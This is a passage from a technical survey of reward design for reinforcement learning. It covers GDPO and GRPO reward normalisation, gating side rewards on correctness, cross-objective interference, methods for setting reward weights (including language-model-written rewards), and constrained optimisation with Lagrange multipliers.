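| Tool calling, Qwen2.5 3B | Accuracy | 31.9 | 39.2 | 40.9 |
| | Correct format | 58.4 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| | Too long | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 7B | Accuracy | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
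| | Too long | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| AIME, Qwen3 4B | Accuracy | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 |
| | Too long | 71.3 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| CodeContests, DeepSeek-R1 7B | Tests passed | 47.3 | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| | Too long | 83.0 | 19.3 | 15.8 |
| | Errors | 29.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

Across the five mathematics benchmarks and three models, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons and was more accurate in 10. On AIME, though, every model was less accurate after training with either method than before. In coding with only the first two rewards, GDPO's test pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's on each of the four benchmarks.

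The researchers also tried GRPO without the division on the smaller tool-calling model. Its accuracy was 29.3%, close to ordinary GRPO's, but none of its answers had the correct format, so keeping the totals apart was not enough.

### Weights against gates

In the mathematics experiments, the models learned to write short answers long before their answers improved. With the smallest model, both methods reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while the correctness reward dropped.

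Lowering the weight on length, an obvious response, had a clear effect only at the lowest weight tested. In tests on DeepSeek-R1 7B with the weight on correctness kept at 1, reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose at 0.25.

GRPO can cancel out the weight on a length reward. Suppose every answer to a hard question is wrong, so a short answer earns only the length weight, w, and a long one earns nothing. Each reward's distance from the group mean and the group's standard deviation are both proportional to w, so w cancels when GRPO divides the first by the second. For that question, a length weight of 0.25 pushes the model towards short answers as strongly as a weight of 1. It is unclear how much this mattered in the experiment, because the training used dynamic sampling, which skips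 some uninformative questions.

The researchers then used a gate, so that only correct answers could earn the length reward. If every answer is wrong, they all earn nothing and there is no push towards shortness. The AIME results for the same model were:

| Length reward | GRPO accuracy | GRPO too long | GDPO accuracy | GDPO too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For any short answer | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
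| Only for correct short answers | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the gate, GDPO did better than the untrained model, which scored 55.4% and wrote overlong answers 86% of the time. Changing the weight also had a useful effect again, as the share of overlong answers rose steadily under both methods when the weight fell from 1 to 0.25.

Other projects protect the main goal in similar ways. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted reward with seven terms to train models to write code, and a program earns the term for speed only if it passes every test. For image captions, Ye and colleagues count the score for good writing only if the caption's length is close enough to that of a reference caption. *GDEPO* (2026) trains a model to prove theorems and gives equal weights to correctness, lack of repetition and brevity. However, correctness alone determines whether the advantage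 is positive, so training never encourages a wrong proof for being short.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes four failed attempts to use GDPO or variants of it and concludes that side rewards should be gated on correctness. These failures are weak evidence against GDPO itself, since one attempt ran out of memory and another was unstable and crashed.

### The hidden weights

Dividing each reward by its own spread also changes the weights. Take a yes/no reward that a fraction p of the answers earn. The mean is p. The successful answers are 1 − p above it and the others are p below it, so

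```
spread² = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)
factor  = 1 / spread = 1 / √(p(1 − p))
```

The factor is 2 when half the answers succeed (p = 0.5), 3.3 when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and about 4.6 when p is 0.05 or 0.95. A goal that the model almost always achieves therefore gets as large a boost as one it almost never achieves.

For example, suppose that 10 of 20 answers are correct, 19 are short, and the one long answer is correct. With equal weights, GDPO's second step gives

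```
correct but long:   +1 − 4.36 = −3.36
wrong but short:    −1 + 0.23 = −0.77
```

A plain sum would give these two answers the same score, but GDPO discourages the correct one far more strongly, because in this group the difference between short and long counts 2.3 times as much as the difference between right and wrong.

Group size limits this effect. A goal contributes nothing if all the answers do equally well on it, so with four answers the most uneven split that counts is three to one, which gives a factor of 2.3. With 16 answers, as in the mathematics experiments, the factor can reach 4.1.

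*DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version of this result, which is that under such methods a goal's influence is proportional to its weight divided by its spread. With fixed weights, the exchange rate between outcomes therefore differs from one question to the next and shifts as the model improves. However, Ichihara and colleagues point out that the units no longer matter. A designer can combine a score from −3 to 3 with a score from 0 to 1 without first putting them on the same scale.

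Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, try to keep this benefit while reducing the influence of nearly complete goals. They multiply each goal's weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the goal's average score as a fraction of its range and γ sets how strong the reduction is. If γ is 0.75 and the averages for the whole batch match those for the group of 20, the multiplier is 0.59 for correctness and 0.11 for length. The correct long answer then scores 0.13 and the wrong short one −0.57.

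This method assumes that a goal far from its maximum can still improve. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be true. If a goal can't improve further, for instance because its reward is faulty, the method keeps giving it weight.

### Later comparisons

Later studies disagree about whether GDPO is better than summing first. The table shows average accuracy as a percentage.

| Study and task | Model | Before training | Sum first | GDPO |
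|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen3 4B | 25.8 | 39.0 | 13.4 |
| Jiang and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen3 8B | 33.3 | 46.3 | 14.7 |
| Jiang and colleagues, tool calling | Qwen2.5 7B | 47.8 | 58.4 | 60.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | DeepSeek-R1 7B | 47.8 | 33.2 | 42.6 |
| Hu and colleagues, coding | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 41.9 | 43.3 | 43.4 |
| Hu and colleagues, coding | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 47.6 | 47.3 | 48.9 |

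Dividing each reward by its own spread probably didn't cause the low mathematics scores in the first two rows. Jiang and colleagues also tested a method that does this but omits GDPO's third step, the rescaling over the whole batch, and it scored 38.8% and 45.4%. This suggests that the batch step, or how they implemented it, lowered the scores. In the original paper, by contrast, training sometimes failed without the batch step.

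In the same tests, their own method, DVAO, scored 42.2% and 47.5%. It multiplies each goal's weight by the goal's spread, which cancels the division:

```
Σ wσ × (r − mean)/σ  ÷  Σ wσ   =   Σ w(r − mean)  ÷  Σ wσ
```

Here r is a goal's reward, w its weight and σ its spread, and the sums run over the goals. The result is the ordinary weighted sum minus its mean, with a different divisor. Hu and colleagues also change only the divisor, using the correlations between the rewards. Their average scores were 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points higher than GDPO's at all four model sizes they tested.

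Each method uses one divisor for all answers to a question, so it changes how strongly the question affects training but not which answers rank higher. If these results hold up, much of the benefit credited to balancing the goals may come from better-sized updates.

Wang and colleagues got a different ranking, with DVAO at 40.0%, below GDPO. Their own method reached 49.9% and was the only one in the comparison to beat the untrained model. Its answers averaged 856 tokens, compared with 487 for GDPO, so it gained accuracy partly by putting less pressure on length. Another method that changes the weights during training, from *SAW* (2026), reached 47.4% at almost the same length. On tool calling, *SAW* itself reports only modest gains over GDPO, because both rewards were already close to their maximum.

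Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, found that GDPO was about 2% more accurate than GRPO on average at answering questions about images. Together, these studies show that GDPO often helps a little but can fail badly, and that the result depends on the model, the task and implementation details.

### When safety is one score among several

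Even when every goal has a similar influence, several of them together can outweigh another. Suppose half the conversations in a group break a safety rule, and each conversation gets four normalised scores, one for safety and three for the task. A conversation that breaks the rule gets −1 for safety. If it is one standard deviation above average on each task score, its total is +2, and training makes it more likely.

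In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to talk with simulated dementia patients. They say that safety failures "cannot be traded against task progress". A separate judge checks each conversation for violations such as coercing a patient or endorsing something unsafe. If the judge finds one, a fixed negative advantage, −λ, replaces the conversation's task advantage at every turn. Training then makes that conversation less likely, however well the rest of it went.

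They add that a violation always ranks below every safe conversation in its group, but this is guaranteed only if λ is greater than 5. Their task advantage is the sum of five scores between −1 and 1, so a very poor but safe conversation could score as low as −5. The veto also works only for violations that the judge notices.

### Cross-objective interference

Even without noise or rescaling, training can move away from the best answer. Suppose a model writes ten answers, and that being correct, being short and being clear each earn 1:

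| Answers | Correct | Short | Clear | Total for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average total is 1.2, so the correct answers score below average and training makes them less likely. An answer that was correct, short and clear would earn 3, the highest possible total, but the model hasn't written one yet. If it first loses the ability to write correct answers, it may never write one that is also short and clear.

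Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, call it *cross-objective interference* when training on a combined score improves some goals while others get worse. They derive a rule for small updates:

```
change in a goal ≈ step size × covariance(goal's reward, combined score)
```

The covariance is positive when answers that do well on the goal also tend to have high combined scores. In the example, the covariance for correctness is −0.04, so correctness falls.

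They tested nine existing ways of combining goals and one of their own on mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The methods included fixed weights, the smooth Chebyshev rule, and several that adjust the weights or combine the gradients during training. They trained three small models with each method, for a total of 30 runs. Interference occurred in 19 runs and always hurt accuracy. Eighteen of those runs were on the two Qwen2.5 models, and the other was on Qwen3 with fixed weights. In a second set of 30 runs, which used GRPO, interference occurred in 21, all but one of them on the Qwen2.5 models.

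One of the Qwen2.5 models was also trained on each goal alone, to test whether accuracy would have declined without the other goals. Final accuracy was 53.5% when accuracy was the only goal and 35.9% with all three goals and fixed weights. Accuracy fell from its peak in both cases, by 5.9 percentage points when it was the only goal and by 14.1 with all three. Most of the decline therefore came from training on the goals together. Training on conciseness alone reduced accuracy to zero.

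The same thing happened on other tasks. When Lu and Jiang trained a model to write programs that were correct and short, the programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19 and the pass rate fell from 56.5% to 42.4%. On a summarising task, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. They became more faithful to the original text but left out nearly all of its content.

The covariance rule explains only some of these failures. In an instruction-following test, helpfulness fell slightly, and its covariance with the combined score was negative on 42% of the prompts. But in the mathematics runs with fixed weights, accuracy fell from about 50% to 36% even though its covariance was almost never negative. The rule predicts the effect of one small update, while these declines built up over hundreds of steps. Lu and Jiang suggest that the model matters too, because training can stall when the model gives very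 little probability to the best answer. That could help explain why Qwen3 did better than Qwen2.5 with the same rewards.

The paper's method, COVER, raises a goal's weight whenever its covariance with the advantage drops below a target. At the highest target tested, final accuracy on one of the Qwen2.5 models rose from 35.8% to 43.5%, while the conciseness score fell from 0.96 to 0.86. By the end, accuracy had 74% of the total weight, so much of the improvement may come from the extra weight on accuracy. COVER did not prevent the summaries from shrinking to a few words. It works best when a goal declines slowly enough for the weights to adjust in time.

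## How designers set the weights

Designers set weights in many ways, from guessing and retraining to having a language model write the whole reward. The more automated methods need less of an engineer's attention, but each requires something else instead.

| Method | Needed beforehand | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | An eye for good behaviour | The engineer's time and a training run per attempt |
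| Rescaling terms | The typical range of each score | A few runs to measure the ranges |
| Automated search | A success measure separate from the reward | Dozens or hundreds of training runs |
| Raising penalties gradually | The final weights | A schedule to choose |
| Fitting to human comparisons | Recorded behaviour and a person to judge it | The judge's time |
| Inferring the intended reward | A reward that works in known environments, and a model of them | Heavy computation |
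| Rewards by language model | A task description and a way to score results | Dozens of training runs per search |

### Trial and error

Designers usually set the weights by trial and error, and nearly all the experts whom Booth and colleagues surveyed had used it for their latest reward. Their grid-world task, Hungry Thirsty, shows how hard it can be to choose even four reward values. Food is in one corner of the grid and water is in another. The agent's aim is to avoid hunger, and it is hungry unless it ate on the last step. On each step it becomes thirsty with a probability of 0.1, and it then can't eat until it drinks.

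The 30 participants had to give a reward to each combination of hunger and thirst. One of them chose

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The order looks sensible, with the best state at 1 and the worst at −1. But the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance in the smaller of the two grids used. If the agent gets there without becoming thirsty, it can expect to eat for about ten steps. Without discounting,

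```
walk to the food        9 × 0.3   =   2.7
eat                    10 × 1     =  10
walk back, thirsty      9 × (−1)  =  −9
total over 28 steps                   3.7

drink for 28 steps     up to 28 × 0.3 = 8.4
```

The average trip is worse still, because the agent becomes thirsty before reaching the food about six times in ten. If the food is only three steps away, the same calculation shows that the trip is better, earning 7.9 over 16 steps compared with at most 4.8 for drinking. A designer who rates the states one at a time will miss this, because the ratings don't include what the agent loses in getting from one state to another.

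When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the participants' final rewards made the intended policy the best one, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners (the 53% failure rate mentioned earlier). Most participants (83%) talked about ranking the states, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. Nearly all (97%) also added rewards or penalties meant to help learning, although the available algorithms could learn from a plain reward of 1 for each step without hunger.

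Participants qualified as experts if they had researched or used reinforcement learning or passed an in-depth course on it. Most were doctoral students, and seven were undergraduates. Each had only an hour. An experienced engineer with more time might do better, though most real tasks are harder than this one.

Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of participants (15 of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layout) *overfitted* their rewards, meaning that they tailored them to a particular algorithm or its settings. The researchers retrained agents on every reward each participant had tried, using three standard algorithms. They counted a participant as overfitting if an earlier reward beat the final one with at least one of the three algorithms by a small set margin, about four extra steps without hunger per episode. Some differences were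 much larger, and one participant dropped a reward that gave about 28 such steps per episode with one algorithm and submitted one that gave 0.2. But the test did not use the participants' own algorithms and settings, so it can't distinguish a reward that suits only one algorithm from a reward that is simply worse.

Booth and colleagues found better evidence of overfitting in a larger computer experiment. They trained agents on 5,196 rewards for the same task and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did during training. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Changing the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, gave a correlation of 0.11. Chance variation between runs probably lowered these figures, but the differences remained when the researchers repeated the most extreme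 cases 1,000 times. Agents trained on one reward averaged at least 43 steps without hunger per episode at a discount factor of 0.8, but at most about 10 at 0.99. An engineer who changes the algorithm may therefore have to retune the weights.

### Putting the terms on a common scale

Many designers rescale the terms before weighting them, so that a term with large numbers doesn't dominate. A common formula is

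```
rescaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)
```

The drinks robot's three policies make 4 to 10 deliveries and 0 to 8 spills per shift. After rescaling, each delivery adds 1/6 to the reward and each spill subtracts 1/8, so with equal weights a spill cancels out 0.75 deliveries. With these weights, the fast and careful policies always tie because each is best on one goal and worst on the other. The fast policy scores 1 − 1 and the careful policy scores 0 − 0.

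Even with equal weights, rescaling therefore makes the tradeoff between deliveries and spills depend on the available policies, not on how much anyone minds a spill. If lids halve the number of spills, the range shrinks to 0 to 4, and avoiding one spill becomes worth 1.5 deliveries, twice as many as before. Dividing each reward by its spread, as GDPO does, has a similar effect within each group of answers.

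Rescaling is most useful when it removes differences that have nothing to do with the goals. *Shape Your Body* (2026) trains robots of many shapes to walk, and averages the penalties for joint movements over the joints so that a robot isn't penalized more for having more joints. The listed weights still range from 0.0001 for sudden changes in velocity to 40 for exceeding a joint's limits. Much of this range presumably comes from the units, since squared accelerations can be very large.

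### Searching against a separate measure of success

If a program can score a trained policy without using the reward, designers can automate the search for weights. An outer loop chooses weights, an inner loop trains an agent with them, and the policy's score guides the next choice. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues tested this in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) on four simulated tasks with three to seven reward weights each. In one, a robot arm wiped a table, and the score was the amount of dirt removed. The agent does not learn from this score, so the score can be a single number at the end of an episode, which would be hard to learn from directly.

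Each search used as much computation as 80 or 133 full training runs, depending on the learning algorithm, and took 4 to 120 hours. To save time, each search trained many settings for a ninth of the full length and continued only with the promising ones. *Bayesian optimisation* saves training runs in a different way. As *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) explains, it fits a statistical model to the results so far, uses it to predict the score for untried weights and the uncertainty of each prediction, and then tries the weights that look most worth testing. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) combines this method with automatic reward writing, treating the choice of terms and the choice of their sizes as separate problems.

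Dierkes and colleagues found that good weights often depended on settings such as the learning rate and discount factor, which agrees with the computer experiment by Booth and colleagues. Searching for weights and settings together gave significantly better results than the baseline in two of the four tasks and competitive results in the other two, with only slightly more computation. They also tried subtracting the standard deviation of the score from its average, which led to much more consistent policies. By this measure, a policy that averages 9 with a standard deviation of 1 ranks above one that averages 10 with a standard deviation of 4.

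When there are few weights, testing a range of values can be enough. Selder and colleagues tried nine effort weights from 0.05 to 20 for their simulated arm. Weights of about 2 or more tended to reduce success, and weights below 0.2 could leave the arm moving inefficiently, so the useful range was about tenfold.

A search works well for shaping terms, because the success measure shows whether they helped, but it can't resolve a real trade-off between goals. If the drinks robot's success measure is the number of deliveries, the search will set the spill penalty to zero. If the measure is deliveries minus 0.7 for each spill, the designer has already chosen the weight. The grid search by Roy and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each requirement a threshold.

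### Raising penalties gradually

Some designers know the final penalties but find that an untrained agent can't learn under them. They can start with smaller penalties and raise them as the agent improves. For example, a beginner robot that gets a reward of 1 per trip and spills on half its trips loses an average of 1 per trip when the penalty for a spill is 4, so it may learn to stay parked. If the penalty starts at 1, the robot gains an average of 0.5 per trip. Once it spills on only one trip in five, it gains an average of 0.2 even with the full penalty.

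Robot designers often change penalty weights on a schedule during training. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), all the penalty weights rise linearly from zero to their final values. The paper reports that this makes training less sensitive to the exact values, and that one set of weights worked for every robot in a large and varied collection, though the researchers adjusted four of the weights to improve the humanoids' gait.

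A schedule can also follow the agent's progress. *GeCCo* (2025) trains a legged robot to make contact with a series of targets. The difficulty level rises if the robot completes at least ten stages in an episode and falls if it completes fewer than five. The penalties start at zero and grow with the level, so a robot that performs poorly doesn't receive the full penalties just because time has passed. *OmniH2O* (2024), which trains a humanoid to copy a person's movements, applies one scaling factor to the negative rewards only. The designer can then raise or lower all the penalties together without changing their relative sizes.

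*Shape Your Body* combines a schedule with a floor, which sets the sum of most reward terms to zero whenever that sum is negative. A floor stops penalties from giving the agent a reason to fall early, but it can also give bad actions and much worse ones the same reward. For example, if progress earns 1, penalties of 3 and 30 both give a reward of 0.

These methods resemble the remedy that Knox and colleagues suggested for crash penalties. They are easier to use for walking, because an untrained policy stumbles constantly and so keeps incurring the penalties as they rise. Unlike Lagrange multipliers, they leave the designer to choose the final weights.

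### Fitting weights to human comparisons

People who can't name a price for a spill may still be able to watch two recordings and say which is better. A reward implies an answer to the same question, since it gives each recording a return. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested whether a score for the agreement between the two helps people choose weights. The score, developed in earlier work, is

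```
coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))
```

where P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X₀ counts pairs that are tied only under the reward, and Y₀ counts pairs that are tied only in the person's judgement. If the reward agrees with the person on 12 of 15 pairs and there are no ties, the coefficient is (12 − 3) / 15 = 0.6. It ranges from −1 to 1. A computer can recalculate it as soon as the designer changes a weight, without training an agent.

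A Sony AI study published in January 2026 had 11 practitioners set the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must land between two flags. One of the researchers, acting as the expert, had judged 148 pairs of video clips, and each participant saw 15 of them. All participants could see the return of each clip under their current weights, and six also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward.

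| | With the coefficient | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 | 5 |
| Average share of successful landings | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Standard error | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Average number of weight adjustments | 44 | 50 |

Participants who had the coefficient also reported a workload about 30% lower. The difference in landings was statistically significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.042), but it depends on very few people. Five success rates can have an average of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.20 only if one is close to 1 and the other four are close to 0. One more good or bad designer in either group could have changed the result considerably. The coefficient also saved little labour, since participants who had it still made 44 adjustments.

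A program can adjust the weights instead. The standard approach uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, which turns the difference between two returns into the probability that a person prefers one recording:

```
P(A preferred to B) = exp(return of A) / (exp(return of A) + exp(return of B))
```

If A's return is 2 higher than B's, the probability that A is preferred is 0.88. The program searches for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. A few mistaken judgements can distort these weights, because the loss for a pair grows without limit as the predicted probability of the recorded choice approaches zero. Muslimani and colleagues propose a smooth version of their coefficient in which each pair's loss can't exceed 2. In their tests on three simulated tasks, it matched or beat the standard method.

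Comparisons between policies can't produce the right weights if no weighted sum fits them all. For example, the office manager may prefer the robot's middle policy to both the fast and the careful one, even though any fixed penalty per spill would get at least one of those comparisons wrong, however many times the manager repeats them.

The manager may also be unable to choose between the fast policy, with six more deliveries, and the careful one, with eight fewer spills. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, point out that practitioners usually throw such answers away, while some methods assume that the person privately weights the goals. They treat "incomparable" as informative, since it becomes more likely when one recording is much better on one goal and much worse on another. Their model estimates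 a separate reward for each goal, so someone still has to choose a trade-off afterwards. They also prove that with two or more goals, fitting any model that meets their basic requirements is a non-convex problem, so a program that improves the fit in small steps may stop at a solution that isn't the best one.

### Inferring the intended reward from the written one

Another approach accepts that the designer's weights may be wrong and asks what the designer probably meant. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environments they have in mind. In their model,

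```
P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × V)
```

where V is the average return, under the intended reward, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment. β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible intended reward.

Suppose the drinks robot's designer tests it in a building where only the fast and careful policies are possible, and writes a spill penalty of 5. The robot is careful. With β at 1, and treating the designer as choosing between one reward that leads to each policy, the model gives

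| Intended price of a spill | Return of careful policy | Return of fast policy | Chance of writing a reward that leads to the careful policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 12% |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 88% |
| 5 | 4 | −30 | over 99.9% |

The written penalty is good evidence that the designer didn't intend a weight of 0.5, but it barely distinguishes an intended weight of 1 from one of 5, because both lead to the same behaviour in that building. If the robot moves to a building where the difference matters, it should be unsure what the designer wants.

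Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot whose designer had planned for dirt, grass and a target but not for lava. Since the training map had no lava, the written reward was equally consistent with any weight on lava. The robot sampled several likely sets of weights and planned for the worst of them, so it avoided lava much more often than a robot that simply maximized the written reward. The method also worked when the robot had only raw measurements of the ground instead of a lava sensor, though it worked less well when a classifier had first sorted the ground into the three familiar types.

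Such a robot avoids anything new, even things the designer would have liked, such as "a giant pot of gold". The method also requires solving a planning problem for each candidate set of weights, and it assumes that some weighted sum of the available measurements is close to the true reward.

The same reasoning can make rewards easier to write. An engineer who fixes a robot's behaviour in one environment often breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each environment. Their program treats each reward as evidence about the true reward and multiplies the probabilities to find weights that explain them all. In tests with 30 online workers on a grid world and 60 on a simulated robot arm, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all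 the environments. In environments the participants had not seen, it also led to 69.8% less regret, the amount of true reward lost compared with the best plan.

The benefits were smaller in further tests on more varied sets of grid worlds, at 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. The method helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant types of ground. When all five were present, each separate reward was as hard to write as a joint one. The saving in time was clear with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. In all these studies, participants saw the desired path and only had to find weights that reproduced it, so the results provide little evidence about people who are still deciding what they want.

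He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, also have the computer choose the next environment, picking the one in which the designer's response would most reduce the uncertainty about the weights. The current reward often fails in these environments. In some of these failures, a car narrowly avoids a collision without breaking any of the predefined rules. In a study with 14 robotics experts on a simplified driving task, this method led to fewer violations than choosing environments at random or by difficulty. But the method has to plan a path for every combination of sampled weights and candidate environments. The experiment used a fast planner, and He and Dragan say that running reinforcement learning for each combination would be intractable.

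### Having a language model write the reward

A language model can take over the engineer's part of the design loop. In Eureka, the model reads the environment's source code and a description of the task, then writes a batch of reward programs. The system trains a policy on each one and keeps the reward whose policy scores best on the task. It then shows the model how each term changed during training, and the model writes the next batch. Among later systems, CARD skips training if a new reward fails to rank earlier successes above earlier failures, and REvolve develops several groups of rewards in parallel and combines the good ones.

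Language models can correct very poor weights if they are given a target result. In *ERFSL*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a model numerical requirements for a simulated data-collection task. The model first chose weights that put the reward terms on a similar scale, then adjusted them using summaries of the training results. When the researchers made the energy weight 500 times too large, the model took an average of 5.2 rounds to meet the requirements, trying five sets of weights per round, or about 26 in total. The average comes from five repetitions on one task.

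*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026, compares six systems using a common benchmark called BIRD. In most cases, one search trained 40 policies, from eight rewards in each of five rounds. REvolve did best on three of the four groups of robot tasks, and no other system was consistently better than the rest. The BIRD researchers also tested 30 design choices, of which only four clearly helped:

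- showing the language model its last four turns
- giving it a summary of the results
- scoring rewards by whether the policy completed the task
- testing each policy at the point in training where its own reward was highest, not at the end.

Further rounds of revision brought smaller and smaller improvements, probably because they mostly retuned coefficients. When the model wrote 16 rewards in total, writing them all at once worked about as well as revising them over several rounds on seven of ten robot-arm tasks, and was worst on the other three. Revision also did not bring the rewards closer to the benchmark's handwritten ones. Over five rounds on these tasks, the distance fell significantly in 1 of 40 combinations of system and task and rose in 10.

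Automated searches share some weaknesses with human trial and error. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) found signs that rewards can overfit the random seed used in the search, so that they work less well when training uses a different seed. A designed reward can also rise while the agent gets no better at the task. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) therefore instructs the model to judge its rewards by a separate acceptance measure.

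The separate measure can be faulty too. Besides the flailing humanoids described earlier, the BIRD researchers found a policy that scored well at scratching a simulated patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with a force of over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Two simple programs they wrote, which made a humanoid hop backwards or rock in place, scored about as well on the walking and crawling tasks as the unnatural trained policies. Watching the policies helps but has limits. The two human raters' judgements of whether a task was complete correlated with the benchmark scores at 0.78 on the robot-arm tasks, but at only 0.36 on the tasks with patients, where a video doesn't show how hard the robot is pressing.

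When a language model writes the reward and nobody specifies the trade-off between goals, the trade-off can depend on which model is used. *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (2026) used several language models to write rewards for routing data through a satellite network. Different models led to different balances between the amount of useful data delivered, delay and route efficiency. An engineer who switches language models may therefore change the network's priorities unintentionally.

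## Stating limits instead of prices

An office manager who can't say how many deliveries a spill is worth may still know that three spills per shift are acceptable. A *constrained Markov decision process* lets the designer use that number directly. The agent has one reward to maximise and one or more costs that must stay within limits:

```
maximise  V(reward)   while   V(cost k) ≤ dₖ   for every cost k
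```

Here V is the expected return for the reward or the cost, and dₖ is the limit on cost k. A policy that meets every limit is *feasible*, and the designer wants the feasible policy with the highest reward.

### How the multiplier moves

Many algorithms for this problem use the *Lagrangian*, which joins the reward and the costs into one quantity:

```
L = V(reward) − Σ λₖ × (V(cost k) − dₖ)
```

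Each λₖ is a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that can't be negative. The algorithm maximizes L over policies and minimizes it over the multipliers. If a policy breaks a limit, the bracket is positive, and raising the multiplier lowers L without bound. If the policy stays below the limit, the bracket is negative, and L is smallest when the multiplier is zero, which leaves only the reward. The policy with the highest L under its worst-case multipliers is therefore the one that earns the most reward while staying within the limits.

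Raising λₖ by a small amount changes L by −(V(cost k) − dₖ) times that amount. To make L smaller, the algorithm has to raise the multiplier when the cost is above its limit and lower it when the cost is below:

```
new λₖ = max(0, λₖ + η × (V(cost k) − dₖ))
```

where η is a step size. Take the drinks robot with a continuous range of speeds, for which the best policy at a spill price of w spills 10 − 5w drinks per shift. With a limit of 3 spills, a step size of 0.1 and a multiplier that starts at zero, the first three updates are

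| Update | λ before | Spills | Spills above the limit | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 7 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 4.75 | 1.75 | 1.225 |

The excess halves with each update. The multiplier approaches 1.4, where the robot spills 3 drinks and makes 9.1 deliveries. This assumes that the robot finds the best policy for each value of the multiplier before the next update.

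Between updates to the multiplier λ, the agent still trains on a weighted sum, the reward minus λ times the cost. The term with the limit, λd, is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which one is best. Any standard algorithm can do this training. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that a fixed penalty is the special case in which the multiplier's step size is zero.

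*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents* trains language-model agents to work within several possible budgets, with one multiplier for each. This 2026 paper shows that once the updates settle, a positive multiplier means the agent meets the limit exactly, and a multiplier of zero means it is at or below the limit. An agent therefore has no reason to stay below a limit if using the whole allowance earns more reward. If the robot's cups get lids that halve the spills, the designer doesn't have to find a new weight, because the multiplier adjusts and settles at 1.6. But the robot speeds up until it makes 12.4 deliveries and spills 3 drinks, as many as before.

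### When no price meets the limit

The multiplier has nowhere to settle if the robot has only its fast, middle and careful policies. The fast and careful policies tie at a price of 0.75. Below that price the robot works fast and spills 8 drinks, 5 too many, and above it the robot is careful and spills none, 3 fewer than the limit. With a step size of 0.04, each fast update raises the multiplier by 0.20 and each careful one lowers it by 0.12:

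```
λ:       0    .20  .40  .60  .80  .68  .88  .76  .64  .84  .72  .92  .80 ...
policy:  F    F    F    F    C    F    C    C    F    C    F    C    C
```

From the first 0.80 on, this pattern repeats every eight updates, with three fast policies and five careful ones. The average over a cycle is exactly 3 spills, but each policy causes either 8 or none. If training stops on a fast update, the robot will break the limit on every shift.

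The best policy that meets the limit on average is the mixture described earlier, which works fast in 3 shifts out of 8. No penalty weight makes this mixture the only best policy. Roy and colleagues note that a constrained task may require a randomised policy to get the best result, whereas an ordinary task always has a best policy that doesn't randomise.

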